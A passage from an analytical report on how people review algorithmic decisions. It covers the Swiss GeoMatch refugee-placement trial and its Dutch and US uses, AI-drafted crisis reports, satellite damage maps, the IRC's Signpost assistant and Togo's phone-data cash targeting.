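| Any adult employed 36 months after placement | 2020–2023 | 47.7% | +5.2 | 1.10 to 9.25 |
| Any adult employed 36 months after placement | 2022–2023 | 48.4% | +5.5 | 0.19 to 10.77 |

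The researchers chose the share of months employed across all cohorts as their main outcome in advance. The gain on this outcome is modest, and its interval barely excludes zero. The gain per adult, rather than per case, is 1.95 percentage points, or about three extra weeks of work over three years, and its interval includes zero (−0.10 to 4.01). The gain at 36 months is larger because the two groups' employment was almost the same during the first year and then diverged.

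Even a small gain can be worthwhile if it is cheap. Bansak and colleagues estimate that GeoMatch improved public finances by about 1,300 Swiss francs per adult, after subtracting assumed running costs of 50 francs. They leave out the one-time cost of developing the tool. The team that built GeoMatch also led the trial, but it had little room to bias the results in the tool's favor because it used random assignment and official employment records, and registered its main analysis before receiving the employment data. The 36-month measure and the separate results for later cohorts were not in the registered plan, so they deserve somewhat less weight.

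### Officers accepted random advice just as often

Officers placed people in the canton shown on their screen in 97.3% of control cases, where the recommendation was random, and 96.5% of GeoMatch cases. They overrode about 27 of 999 random recommendations and 35 of 1,001 optimised ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). A rough 95% interval ranges from following GeoMatch 2.3 percentage points less often than the random recommendations to following it 0.7 points more often, so any preference for the better advice was very slight.

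Only 8.5% of control cases went to the canton that GeoMatch would have recommended for them. Officers therefore approved hundreds of placements that GeoMatch would not have made.

Perhaps the officers could not tell good advice from poor. They had not met the families, the register did not record schooling or past jobs, and only the canton shown on the screen differed between the two procedures. The optimised canton was also only two points better on average, while outcomes varied widely from case to case. Among control cases placed in 2022 and 2023, 39% had no employment at all in three years. Even someone who knows the cantons well would find it very hard to see such a small advantage against that much variation.

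Alternatively, officers may have seen overrides as a way to handle facts missing from the register, and never tried to judge job prospects. They could explain each override in free text, and many cited family ties, family-reunification rules or medical needs that required a particular canton. Random assignment spreads such families evenly across both groups, so officers who overrode only for these reasons would follow both kinds of advice equally often, regardless of its quality. Officers had also screened out most constrained cases before the computer made its draw, which would explain why overrides were rare.

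The free-text reasons make this second explanation quite convincing. The explanation also suggests that the high adherence rates did not come from automation bias of the kind seen in the flight simulator. SEM already placed free cases almost at random, so an officer who accepted a random canton was following policy.

Both explanations can be true, and under either one the officers were not checking GeoMatch's employment predictions. If a programming error had swapped the models for two cantons, officers would probably have approved about 97% of the resulting recommendations, as they did with random ones. SEM could test their ability by showing them two cantons for the same family, one of them GeoMatch's choice, and asking which offers better job prospects. If they picked GeoMatch's canton only half the time, they clearly could not judge this part of the recommendation.

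### A failure that takes three years to appear

GeoMatch's first models in the trial were trained on data from refugees who arrived before the COVID-19 pandemic. Refugees who found work in Switzerland were concentrated in restaurants, hotels and other face-to-face services, and many worked in cleaning and construction. The government closed restaurants and shops in March 2020 and did not lift most of the remaining restrictions until February 2022. In an example of distribution shift, a canton where young Afghan men had readily found kitchen work in 2017 might have had no jobs for them in 2020.

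GeoMatch produced no measurable gain in months employed for cases placed in 2020 and 2021. To find out why, Bansak and colleagues ranked the 26 cantons for each adult by predicted employment. GeoMatch had moved people towards the top of their lists in both the pandemic cohorts and the later ones. In the later cohorts, people placed in higher-ranked cantons worked more. In the pandemic cohorts, rank made almost no difference to employment within the upper half of the list, where most of GeoMatch's recommendations fell.

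An officer could not have noticed this while placing families, because the screen still showed a plausible canton for each one. She knew from the news that restaurants were closed, but not whether a particular family should go to Bern or to Vaud. The three-year outcome for a family placed in January 2020 was complete only in early 2023. Earlier results would not have helped much, because the two groups barely differed in the first year, when refugees in the control group worked in only 7% of months. She also did not know which of her cases had come from GeoMatch.

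Developers retrained the models about every three months, but on three-year outcomes. People who had arrived in 2018 or 2019 would have added some pandemic months to the training data during the trial, but nobody placed during the pandemic had a complete three-year record until 2023, when the trial was nearly over. One way to get an earlier warning might have been to compare the number of refugees in each canton who found a job within a year with the number the models implied. This is a form of sample check on the whole system, and it requires records from every canton rather than closer attention to individual files.

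The pandemic is a plausible but unproven explanation for the weak early results. The researchers had warned in their plan that it might weaken the predictions, but they had not planned the comparison between cohorts. The gain was 4.6 points larger in the later cohorts than in the earlier ones (p = 0.039 after adjusting for the refugees' characteristics, p = 0.070 without adjustment). Only 291 cases date from 2020, too few to detect a modest effect.

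At 36 months, all cohorts together had gained 5.2 points and the later ones 5.5, which suggests that the early cohorts gained between 4 and 5, though with a very wide margin of error. The early cohorts reached that mark in 2023 or 2024, long after restaurants had reopened. GeoMatch's recommendations may have helped these families only after the pandemic.

The failure also did little harm, because when the predictions stopped working, GeoMatch's placements were about as good as those of the lottery it had replaced. The same kind of failure could do more harm at an agency whose algorithm replaces experienced judgement.

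### What the officers contributed

Officers were involved in every group in the trial, so its results cannot show whether they improved the placements. Bansak and colleagues conclude that predictive tools can improve important public decisions when they support human decision-makers instead of replacing them. GeoMatch worked in that role, but the trial provides no evidence that employment would have been lower if SEM had applied the recommendations automatically.

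The officers cannot have changed average employment by much, because they overrode only about 35 of the 1,001 GeoMatch recommendations. Even if every override had lowered the family's employment rate by 20 percentage points, the average would have fallen by only 0.7 points.

The override may have mattered a great deal to those 35 families. A refugee who needs regular treatment at a specialist clinic gains little from a canton with more restaurant jobs. The trial recorded employment and moves between cantons but not health or family life, so it left out the most likely benefits of having an officer review the recommendation. SEM could hardly measure these benefits by forbidding overrides at random, because some patients would end up far from their clinic. It could instead ask experienced staff to re-examine a sample of past cases, including those where the officer accepted the recommendation,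 and record how often the officer had missed or misjudged a medical or family need.

### Why the predicted gains were larger

Before the trial, all published estimates of GeoMatch's benefits came from backtests, which apply an algorithm to past cases to estimate what would have happened if an agency had followed it. The developers' original Swiss backtest, from 2018, predicted that third-year employment would rise 11 points, from 15% to 26%. The closest figure from the trial is the share of adults employed at 36 months, which was 4.6 points higher (interval 0.8 to 8.5) than the control group's 44.8%.

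Some of the shortfall arose because the trial was more constrained than the backtest. The backtest had no nationality quotas, so the algorithm could send people to cantons where their compatriots or their language gave them an advantage. It also placed a whole year's arrivals at once, with more information about each person. In the trial, GeoMatch had to place cases one by one and could use only half of the available places.

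Backtests can also overstate gains because of the winner's curse. Suppose a family would be employed in 20% of months in any canton, but the models' estimates range from 15% to 25% because of random errors. The optimiser picks the canton with the 25% estimate. A backtest that uses the same models to evaluate this choice will show a gain of five percentage points that does not exist.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a simulated refugee programme in which no placement method could beat random assignment. The backtest method from the 2018 paper still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Training one model to choose placements and another to evaluate them does not reliably prevent such false gains, because both models can make the same systematic errors. A model that is accurate for historical placements can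 also mislead, because it may be much less accurate for the unusual placements that an optimiser selects.

The developers replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), using American data. One of their methods looks only at refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. It gives more weight to those in rarely used locations and uses their actual rather than predicted employment. On the 2018 data, this method gave a gain of 14.2 points, close to the original method's 13.2, but with an interval from −0.4 to 28.8. On a newer dataset, it gave 4.3 points, against 8.4 from the models, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. Some other variants produced intervals entirely above zero. The results are reassuring about the general size of the gains, but with intervals this wide, the estimates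 could still be considerably too high.

The Swiss trial offers a better test because it compares predictions with outcomes for people the algorithm actually placed. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points in months employed and the trial found 3.9, so the winner's curse evidently had little effect on those predictions. The models also predicted a gain for the pandemic cohorts, but the trial did not detect one.

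### Global Refuge in the United States

Global Refuge, an American resettlement agency with local partners in more than 50 cities, began using GeoMatch in April 2023. Its staff had previously met every week to match families to cities using spreadsheets and paper binders. According to Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement*, GeoMatch showed them each family's needs and each site's languages, services and free places on one screen, and they could place a case in minutes. The lab's *Harnessing AI For Refugee Placement* adds that the launch covered refugees without ties in the United States, for whom the agency had the most freedom to choose a city.

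The first version of the tool matched refugees' needs to services and balanced the numbers between sites. It did not recommend cities based on predicted employment, which the lab planned to add later. Staff praise for the tool is therefore evidence that it saved time, not that refugees found more work.

Staff could also check much more of what this version showed them than the Swiss officers could. If the tool proposes a city because it has a Dari interpreter and a trauma counsellor, staff can call the local office to check. Stanford University's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions* describes how staff at one American agency noticed that the tool might send too many families to the same place at once. They kept their own spreadsheet of recent placements until the developers found out and added the numbers to the screen. The staff noticed this problem without understanding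 the algorithm because they could count arrivals themselves.

In *Place Matters*, an undergraduate essay at the University of Chicago, Achugamonu (2025) criticises GeoMatch's developers for overstating its potential on limited testing. In the American backtest, predicted employment rose from 34% to 48%, but this measured only whether someone in the family had a job 90 days after arrival. A tool that maximises that number could favour cities with plenty of quick, insecure work. The Swiss trial partly addresses the complaint about testing, and it also found more people in jobs lasting at least six months. But SEM had chosen a three-year target, so the result is only limited reassurance about using a 90-day one.

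### The Dutch pilot

The Dutch asylum reception agency, COA, started a GeoMatch project in 2021 to help place refugees in 35 labour market regions. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how it works from 35 documents they obtained through freedom-of-information requests with the journalists' collective Follow the Money.

A COA employee first interviews the refugee about work, family and health. GeoMatch then suggests three regions, and the employee may add up to three more. The interview gives the employee far better independent evidence than a Swiss placement officer has, but a separate decision-maker picks the region from the combined list.

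The interviewer also sees GeoMatch's suggestions before drafting a recommendation, which makes anchoring more likely. COA could easily reverse the order, because its employees have already done the interview. Writing down a region before seeing the algorithm's three would take perhaps another minute, and COA could then see how often the interviewer and the algorithm disagree.

COA agreed with the developers not to show employees which factors weigh most in the predictions. According to the technical documentation, "focusing too much on individual predictions" would give an incomplete picture of GeoMatch's purpose. This is fair, since GeoMatch trades one family's prospects against another's. But Alajak and colleagues object that employees then cannot challenge a suggestion or explain it to the refugee. A list of influential factors could help an employee notice, for example, that the model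 had given almost no weight to ten years of nursing, though it would not show whether a region was right for someone.

Alajak and colleagues found that age, date of placement, nationality, language and sex dominated the predictions, while work experience had little influence, even IT experience in regions known for technology. They conclude that GeoMatch does not match skills to jobs in any meaningful way and risks discrimination. The concern about discrimination is serious, and a consultancy's impact assessment also warned that country of birth and language can stand in for ethnicity. The conclusion about skills is weaker because the rankings measure a factor's influence across all refugees, so experience that few of them have will rank low even if it matters greatly to those few. The study used only documents, with no interviews with refugees or caseworkers.

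The definition of success is a simpler problem. The Dutch model predicts whether someone will have any job, even for a single day, during the first year after moving into municipal housing. COA aims to raise first-year employment by four percentage points. That target looks ambitious because the two groups in Switzerland were nearly level for the whole first year, although the Dutch models do have data on education and work experience.

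COA still intends to introduce GeoMatch on a large scale, according to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*. The Utrecht researchers want COA to stop, at least until the system is transparent and properly auditable. The Swiss trial weakens the argument that GeoMatch cannot help refugees find work. It does much less to settle whether GeoMatch discriminates, because its results are averages over a group in which only one adult in six was a woman.

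## Crisis reports and damage maps after disasters

Nobody could judge the Swiss placements until three years had passed. Earthquake damage can be checked much sooner, because anyone in the street can see which houses have fallen. But aid agencies have to decide where to send help before their staff have reached most of the streets.

### Deciding before anyone has looked

A magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck central Myanmar on 28 March 2025, during an armed conflict. OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, asked for satellite analysis within a couple of hours, according to UNOSAT (2025), the UN's satellite mapping centre. UNOSAT delivers its first assessments within 24 to 72 hours. OCHA chose 700 of more than 2,000 places where it could send assessment teams. It put hard-to-reach areas with visible destruction first, then accessible areas with visible destruction, and then areas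 with little visible damage. It also weighed security, transport and population density.

Its staff had population data, a map of how strongly the ground had shaken, and whatever colleagues could send them. Connections were so poor that PDFs were sometimes the only way to get information to people in the field.

The pathologists working against a countdown could examine the tissue image, but in the first days of a disaster, the evidence needed to check a report or map often hasn't been collected. If nobody has visited a town, an analyst with an afternoon to check its damage map can't do much better than one with two minutes.

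### Three errors in GANNET's crisis reports

Data Friendly Space (DFS), an organisation that analyses data for aid agencies, runs GANNET SituationHub, which drafts situation reports. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a stored collection of documents and a language model summarises them. People choose the sources, the software collects material from them automatically, and analysts review the drafts before publication. *Beyond the algorithm* (Mahanta and Johnson, 2026) gives DFS's own account of what went wrong.

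After the Myanmar earthquake, GANNET took in government propaganda that had the wording and layout of ordinary crisis updates. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, a UN data service, flagged it during a manual review. By then the propaganda had already entered GANNET's analysis, and DFS staff removed it from the reports meant for responders. Spotting it took knowledge of Myanmar's politics and media, since a reviewer who only compared the draft with its sources would have found that they matched. Mahanta and Johnson argue that filters must allow for disinformation that imitates legitimate sources, but the specific fix they report is the removal of this material.

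GANNET also cited a UNICEF appeal document while drawing its information from a similar one about Cameroon, because the software had tagged the documents wrongly. Mahanta and Johnson do not say who noticed this or when, but they explain that analysts report such errors to the technical team, which adjusts the system. A reviewer who knows nothing about Myanmar can catch this mistake by opening the cited document and looking for the figure, but a hurried reader is likely to trust a UNICEF citation without checking it.

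In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, GANNET merged information about Gaza and the West Bank. This made the emergency in Gaza look milder than it was and misrepresented what people in the West Bank needed. Every sentence in such a report could have a genuine source, so checking citations would not have revealed the error. To recognize it, analysts had to know that the two places were in very different situations. They edited individual drafts before publication, and because the error kept recurring, the technical team reconfigured GANNET to report by governorate, the local administrative district.

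The analysts' work in the Palestinian territories also involved decisions that no source document could settle. One source uses "occupation forces" where another uses "Israeli military", and an aid agency that picks the wrong term may lose access to the people it serves. DFS decided not to name certain organisations, partly to protect staff. Mahanta and Johnson admit that this sacrifices some descriptive accuracy. It seems right for people to make this trade-off knowingly instead of defaulting to the most common phrase in the news.

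Mahanta and Johnson conclude that combining people and AI in this way works, but their evidence is fairly weak. They describe errors that people caught but don't say how many reports were reviewed or how many errors were found after publication. An honest account like this could still come from a team that misses half of its system's mistakes. It is also a little worrying that an outside organisation caught the propaganda after DFS's choice of sources had let it through. DFS could measure how well its review works by slipping a few reports with known errors into the queue and counting how many the analysts stop.

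### How a damage map is made

Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that people still make most rapid damage maps by looking at satellite images. This is slow, especially when several disasters happen at once. Automated models are faster but prone to errors under distribution shift. For example, a model trained on images of flattened wooden houses may not recognise a concrete building whose floors have collapsed onto each other.

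Microsoft's mapping tool, HASTE, avoids some of this by training a new model for each disaster. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, describe the process:

1. The analyst loads satellite images taken after the disaster, and HASTE adds the outlines of known buildings from public map data.
2. The analyst marks some damaged buildings, some intact ones and some background.
3. HASTE trains a small neural network on these examples and uses it to label every pixel in the image.
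4. For each building, HASTE calculates a damage score, which is the number of pixels labelled as damaged divided by the number of usable pixels inside the outline.
5. The analyst can then label a separate sample of buildings by eye, and HASTE compares its own results with that sample.

If a building's outline contains 400 usable pixels and the network labels 240 of them as damaged, the building scores 0.6. The map's user chooses the score above which a building counts as damaged.

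One round of marking, training and review takes an hour or two. In a quicker method, the analyst clicks on a few buildings and HASTE rescores the others within seconds. After the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, images became available at 9 am and the team delivered its map by 1 pm.

Checking such a map on the ground takes far longer. After earthquakes on Venezuela's coast in June 2026, HASTE flagged 8,400 of about 69,000 cloud-free buildings as damaged. At ten minutes a building, inspecting the flagged ones would take 1,400 hours. Inspecting the rest to find the damaged buildings that HASTE had missed would take roughly another 10,000 hours.

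### What ground surveys found

Precision is the share of buildings flagged on a damage map that are actually damaged, and recall, or sensitivity, is the share of damaged buildings that the map flags. After a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, a forerunner of HASTE mapped the damage in under two hours per scene, with 86% precision and 80% recall when checked against field data. It missed one damaged building in five, which is a good result for a map made that quickly.

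The results were much worse after the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, tested one map from Microsoft and its partners and another from Google and the World Food Programme. Each map found three of seven damaged health facilities, a sensitivity of 43%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 82%. The results are more troubling when the facilities are split by type.

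| | Dialysis centres | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the true condition | Ground data from a Turkish medical institute | Two people reading satellite images |
| Facilities | 13 | 25 |
| Damaged | 4 | 3 |
| Damaged and found by Microsoft's map | 0 | 3 |
| Damaged and found by Google's map | 1 | 2 |
| Undamaged but flagged by Microsoft's map | 0 | 2 |
| Undamaged but flagged by Google's map | 0 | 1 |

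The maps did well on hospitals and badly on dialysis centres. Hospitals are usually bigger, which may make their damage easier to see. But the researchers also judged hospital damage from satellite images, so they could not tell when the maps missed damage that is invisible from above. Only the dialysis centres had ground data, which showed that the two maps together found one of four damaged centres. The sample is tiny, but it is a reason to telephone a centre that looks intact on such a map before sending kidney patients there.

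The maps also missed some of the worst damage. Ramachandran and colleagues found six buildings that appeared completely destroyed but that one or both maps had not marked as damaged. Robinson and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's map missed some damage because rubble often falls outside a building's outline and so doesn't count towards the building's score.

Ramachandran and colleagues also tried counting a facility as damaged if it stood in one of the worst-hit patches of the city. Sensitivity rose to 71% for Microsoft's map and 57% for Google's, but false alarms also increased for both. These maps are probably more useful for choosing which neighbourhood to visit first than for judging whether a particular clinic is open.

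A much larger comparison from the same earthquakes, *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites* (2025), suggests that having a person double-check the image may not help much. It compared maps with a very large set of ground observations using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Maps made from radar scored 0.47, while three made from ordinary optical images scored between 0.15 and 0.24. Optical images did worse whether software or people interpreted them, so a reviewer who checks an optical map against the same image is likely to miss much of the same damage. Within ten days, radar satellites covered the whole affected area, while the detailed optical images covered only 5.4% of it.

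People can misjudge damage even in sharper images. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) had people label damage to 15,814 buildings after three American hurricanes, using both drone and satellite images. The two labels disagreed for 29% of buildings, and the satellite labels showed significantly less damage. Without ground inspections, nobody can tell which label was right when they disagreed. Manzini and colleagues also cite a National Academies report on Hurricane Laura in Louisiana, where repairable houses were demolished because people misread damage in drone images. The agencies involved stopped relying on virtual inspections.

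These findings affect how to interpret the high scores that mapping teams often report. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, HASTE had 96% recall and 82% precision in the Black River area. Robinson and colleagues state that such figures measure agreement with an expert's reading of the image, except in places like Rolling Fork, where field data exist.

### Mistakes that staff can see from a desk

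Some faults in a damage map are visible to people who have never been near the disaster. In 2024, researchers at Texas A&M University ran a damage model on drone images from Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and the researchers inspected every result by hand before passing any to emergency managers, as Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, report. ("sUAS" is a term for small drones.)

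The model's speed made little difference to the total time, because the images took about a day to reach the researchers over poor connections. At Dekle Beach, a coastal community hit by Helene, the field team shrank the image to send it faster. The researchers judged the model's results invalid and withheld them (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System*). They received the full-resolution image only after the field team had left, and 82.6% of the labels changed when they ran the model again.

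The researchers could stop those results without knowing the true condition of any house, just by recognising that the image was much coarser than the ones the model had learned from. They also noticed that the building outlines at Dekle Beach did not line up with the buildings. Fixing this took 13 manual adjustments for 46 outlines and changed 39% of the labels.

This is one of the clearest examples of review working under time pressure, but the reviewers had built the system and knew how it failed. Manzini and colleagues say that relying on the research team for this oversight is not sustainable. They trained 91 disaster practitioners to use the system, and only one question they received was about how well the model performed. The practitioners cared more about whether the results would fit into their existing work, so it isn't clear that anyone else would check the results if the researchers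 stopped.

### Districts that look safe because little data comes from them

A reviewer at a desk can examine only what a system shows her. During Hurricane Melissa, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building outlines in Black River. HASTE marks such buildings as unknown, whereas a summary that counted only confirmed damage would have treated them as undamaged.

Suppose two districts have 10,000 buildings each. In the first, every building is visible in the satellite image, and the map correctly marks 2,000 as damaged. In the second, cloud hides 8,000 buildings, and the map correctly marks 1,000 of the remaining 2,000 as damaged. An agency that ranks districts by the number of buildings marked as damaged will send its trucks to the first. But half of the visible buildings in the second district are damaged, and if the hidden ones are similar, the true total is about 5,000. A reviewer could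 inspect all 3,000 marked buildings, find no mistakes and still approve the wrong ranking.

Reports written by people also have gaps, and these are less random than the gaps caused by clouds. A town that has lost its phone mast sends no situation reports, so a system like GANNET has little to summarise about it. Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, describes tools that combined data on conflict, displacement and food to compare regions. In several cases, the areas with the weakest data were also the most vulnerable, and the tools sometimes understated their risk. Utkar writes for Omdena, the company behind the projects he describes, so this admission is more credible than his praise for the tools.

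Fieldwork after the Myanmar earthquake could easily have left the same gap. Staff uploaded more than 1,000 photographs to help check UNOSAT's maps, but an OCHA official explained that they went to places where the maps showed clusters of damage. Such visits can't reveal a damaged village that the map left blank, just as home visits to selected households can't reveal who was left out. OCHA's ranking also put areas with little visible damage last.

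Even a perfect map of collapsed buildings would leave out much of the need for aid. For example, it would show little damage in a district full of displaced people living under tarpaulins, because few buildings there could collapse. According to UNOSAT, 4.3 million people in the areas worst affected by the Myanmar earthquake already needed help before it struck, and the earthquake added another 2 million. *When the ground shakes in a fractured state* (See, Opdyke and Banki, 2025) argues that aid agencies in Myanmar should therefore look beyond visible earthquake damage.

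Analysts can reduce the problem without knowing what the missing data would show. Utkar recommends flagging regions with weak data for closer review instead of giving them low priority. A damage map can show how much of each district is visible in the satellite images, and a situation report can list the districts that have sent nothing for two days.

An agency can also send a few teams to randomly chosen places that look safe. OCHA left roughly 1,300 potential sites off its list. If it had visited 20 of them at random and found serious damage in three, it would have estimated about 195 badly damaged sites among the 1,300, with a 95% interval from around 40 to 490. That estimate is very rough, but OCHA could have learned from it that its list was missing a good deal. Those 20 visits would take teams away from places with known destruction, though, and I expect most field coordinators would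 refuse to make them in the first two days. Phone calls to local clinics or monks might be an easier way to start.

### Signpost and the speed limit that review sets

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid agency, runs Signpost, an online information service for people in crisis. Its moderators, many of them displaced themselves, answer individual questions. In a six-month IRC test in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya, an AI assistant drafted answers for the moderators. Annan (2026), in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, reports that moderators and protection officers scored the drafts on whether they were safe, centred on the client and sensitive to trauma. The share of drafts that passed rose from 52% to 77%.

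Signpost's evaluation document records that protection officers also noticed the chatbots giving people commands in an authoritative tone, a fault the original standards did not cover. The team added a scoring category to track it. As with the propaganda in Myanmar, people who knew the work caught a problem in text that read well.

The IRC estimates that staff productivity rose by nearly 70%. With roughly one draft in four still failing, it required a person to review every answer before sending it and did not use the model for the most sensitive questions.

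This review limits how much faster a moderator can work. Suppose she needs ten minutes to answer a message alone. Working 70% faster reduces this to about 5.9 minutes. If she rewrites one draft in four from scratch, rewriting takes an average of 2.5 minutes per message, which leaves 3.4 minutes for reading and checking. Perfect drafts would eliminate the rewriting, but if she still checked each one properly, she could work only about three times as fast as she did alone.

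An organisation can exceed that limit only by checking less, and the IRC has been careful about this. Signpost's plan for 2025 included a framework for deciding whether AI should answer clients directly. The IRC then built Signpost AI, a platform for creating and testing AI agents with defined roles, safety rules and limits on what they may discuss. It wants agents that can detect when a request is beyond their limits and that answer directly only when they have proved reliable. It has piloted them in eight countries, mostly to support staff but in some places to deal directly with users.

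The IRC can't decide when to take that step from the pass rate alone. Even at 95%, a service that sent 1,000 unreviewed answers a day would send 50 bad ones. If most were clumsy replies about office hours, the faster service might well justify them, but a single wrong answer about where to find shelter from a violent husband could get someone killed. The IRC would need pass rates for each kind of question and a reliable way to recognise high-risk questions before the model answers them.

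## Emergency cash in Togo

The IRC could have a moderator check every answer its AI drafted for a client because a draft takes only minutes to read. In 2020 the government of Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, used a model to choose who would get emergency cash and had no comparable way to check each choice. More than half the population lived below the international poverty line, but officials had no current register showing who the poorest were. The last census, from 2011, had not recorded income or wealth, a more recent survey had covered only about 6,000 households, and the pandemic ruled out home visits.

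The government launched its programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language), in April 2020. It first paid informal workers, mainly around the capital, using the occupations on a new voter list to identify them. In November it expanded to rural areas with money from the charity GiveDirectly. Occupations there varied too little to pick out the poorest, and the money would cover only 29% of the people who registered in the eligible areas. *Novissi Togo* (Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues, 2023), a case study by the government and the World Bank, reports that 519,972 people had registered for the rural programme by August 2021 and 138,531 had received payments.

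A ten-minute call to each registrant would have taken about 87,000 hours, or some 50 years of full-time work for one person. The caller would also have had to trust answers from people whose payments depended on what they said.

### How the phone score worked

In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method they developed for Togo's government. They first ranked the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, by wealth, which another model had estimated from satellite images. The government chose the 100 poorest cantons and later added the next 100.

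In September 2020, interviewers phoned people who appeared to live in the first 100 cantons and completed 8,915 usable surveys. Measuring everything a household consumes takes hours, so the 40-minute call covered simpler facts such as possessions and family circumstances. The researchers then estimated daily consumption from the answers using a proxy means test, a formula they had fitted to an earlier in-person survey.

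With the respondents' consent, the researchers matched these estimates to records from the two phone companies. The records covered the time, place and length of calls, along with texts, mobile data use and mobile-money transactions, but not the content of calls or texts. The researchers reduced each person's records to roughly a thousand numbers, such as the number of contacts and the share of calls made in each prefecture (a larger district). They then trained a model made of boosted decision trees, like GeoMatch's, to find which patterns went with poverty, and used it to score all 5.8 million subscribers in the country.

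Applicants dialled a short code on any basic phone and entered their name and voter number. Software checked that they were registered to vote in an eligible canton and that their phone number was on a list of people predicted to live on less than $1.25 a day. Those who passed received their first payment by phone almost immediately. Each instalment was about $15 for women and $12 for men.

### What an officer could find out about one applicant

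Suppose a woman in an eligible canton registered, received no money and called the programme's toll-free line. An officer with access to the system could have confirmed that her registration had gone through, that her voter card was from the right canton and that her number was missing from the list, but could not have told her why.

The researchers had given the government only the phone numbers of people who qualified, without their scores or phone records. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*, the team's own account, presents this as a privacy safeguard. This was sensible because phone records can reveal where people sleep and whom they call. But it also meant that officials could not tell whether an unsuccessful applicant had narrowly missed the cutoff, looked well off, or had no score.

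The model could score only SIM cards used to make a call or send a text between March and September 2020, so 27% of the registrations in November and December had no score. Aiken and colleagues suspect that these applicants had bought new cards or used spare ones. If the list had shown which numbers lacked a score, an officer could have asked those applicants whether their card was new or a spare.

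Seeing the score would have helped less. The score would have been as hard to follow as GeoMatch's predictions, and a phone record does not always describe one person. Lawson and colleagues cite an estimate that 22% of SIM cards in Togo are shared. If an officer had learned that the applicant shared her card with a brother who traded in the capital, the officer would have had good reason to distrust the score but no better one to use instead.

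Accounts differ on whether rejected applicants were notified. A process chart in Lawson and colleagues' study shows that they received no message, and that hotline staff told those who called that they might still qualify later. Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024) write in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* that rejected applicants received a text saying they were not eligible at this time. Neither account describes a way to have a score reconsidered. Applicants would also have struggled to dispute a score, because many people in Kahn and colleagues' first interviews in rural Togo did not know what phone records contained. Some thought phone companies recorded their conversations.

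The government hired an outside auditor to reconcile the payments every day. These checks could show that the money had gone to people on the list, but not that the right people were on it.

### Testing the whole list

Aiken and colleagues used the phone survey to estimate how often the method failed. They trained the model on nine tenths of the respondents, scored the remaining tenth, and repeated this until everyone had a score from a model trained without their answers. Then they simulated paying the 29% with the lowest scores and counted how many of the poorest 29%, according to the proxy means test, would have been left out. They repeated the simulation for other ways of choosing recipients.

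| Who gets paid first | Poorest 29% reached | Poorest 29% left out |
|---|---|---|
| People with the lowest phone scores | 47% | 53% |
| Farm workers, the poorest occupation | 41% | 59% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 39% | 61% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33% | 67% |
| People drawn by lottery | 30% | 70% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 22% | 78% |

The model missed more than half of the poorest people, but it missed fewer than the two alternatives the government had considered. Its exclusion errors were 13% lower than if the government had paid everyone in the poorest prefectures, and 21% lower than if it had paid everyone in the poorest cantons. Aiken and colleagues report a range of 4 to 21% because they include a simulated nationwide programme, in which the model missed 50% of the poorest and choosing by canton missed 52%. GiveDirectly estimates that the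 rural programme reached 4,000 to 8,000 more people in poverty than it would have under the geographic options.

A full register of households would have allowed more accurate targeting than the phone model. In the nationwide simulation, selecting households by their possessions would have missed 46% of the poorest, and a proxy means test would have missed 37%. The phone model made 9 to 35% more exclusion errors than these methods. The 37% is probably too low, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey, and such formulas become less accurate as they age.

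Given the survey's size, sampling error should shift the 53% figure by only about two percentage points either way. The proxy means test used to measure who was poor is a bigger problem. It explained 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, and a version fitted only to rural households explained just 17%. Some people the test counted as wrongly excluded may therefore not have been among the poorest.

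The test was also poorly suited to a sudden crisis. A tailor who loses her customers in a lockdown still has the same radio, schooling and children. The World Bank reports on its data blog that more sophisticated algorithms cannot detect a fall in welfare if the facts they use have not changed. The evaluation could therefore provide little evidence about whether Novissi missed people whom the pandemic had just made poor. The researchers planned a large in-person survey for early 2021, but postponed it indefinitely because of a new wave of infections.

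### Fairness and people without phones

Aiken and colleagues also used the earlier in-person survey to test whether the model ranked some groups as richer than they were. They compared households by the head's gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They found small differences in accuracy but no group that the model systematically excluded. The geographic methods produced the largest disparities.

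This is good evidence about the model but weaker evidence about the programme, because the comparison covered only households with an active phone number. In rural Togo, 71% of men owned a phone but only 33% of women did. Households that gave surveyors no phone number lived on an average of $1.75 per person per day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

Innovations for Poverty Action notes that someone without a phone could buy a cheap SIM card and register on a neighbour's phone. But a card bought after September had no call history, so its owner would have had no score.

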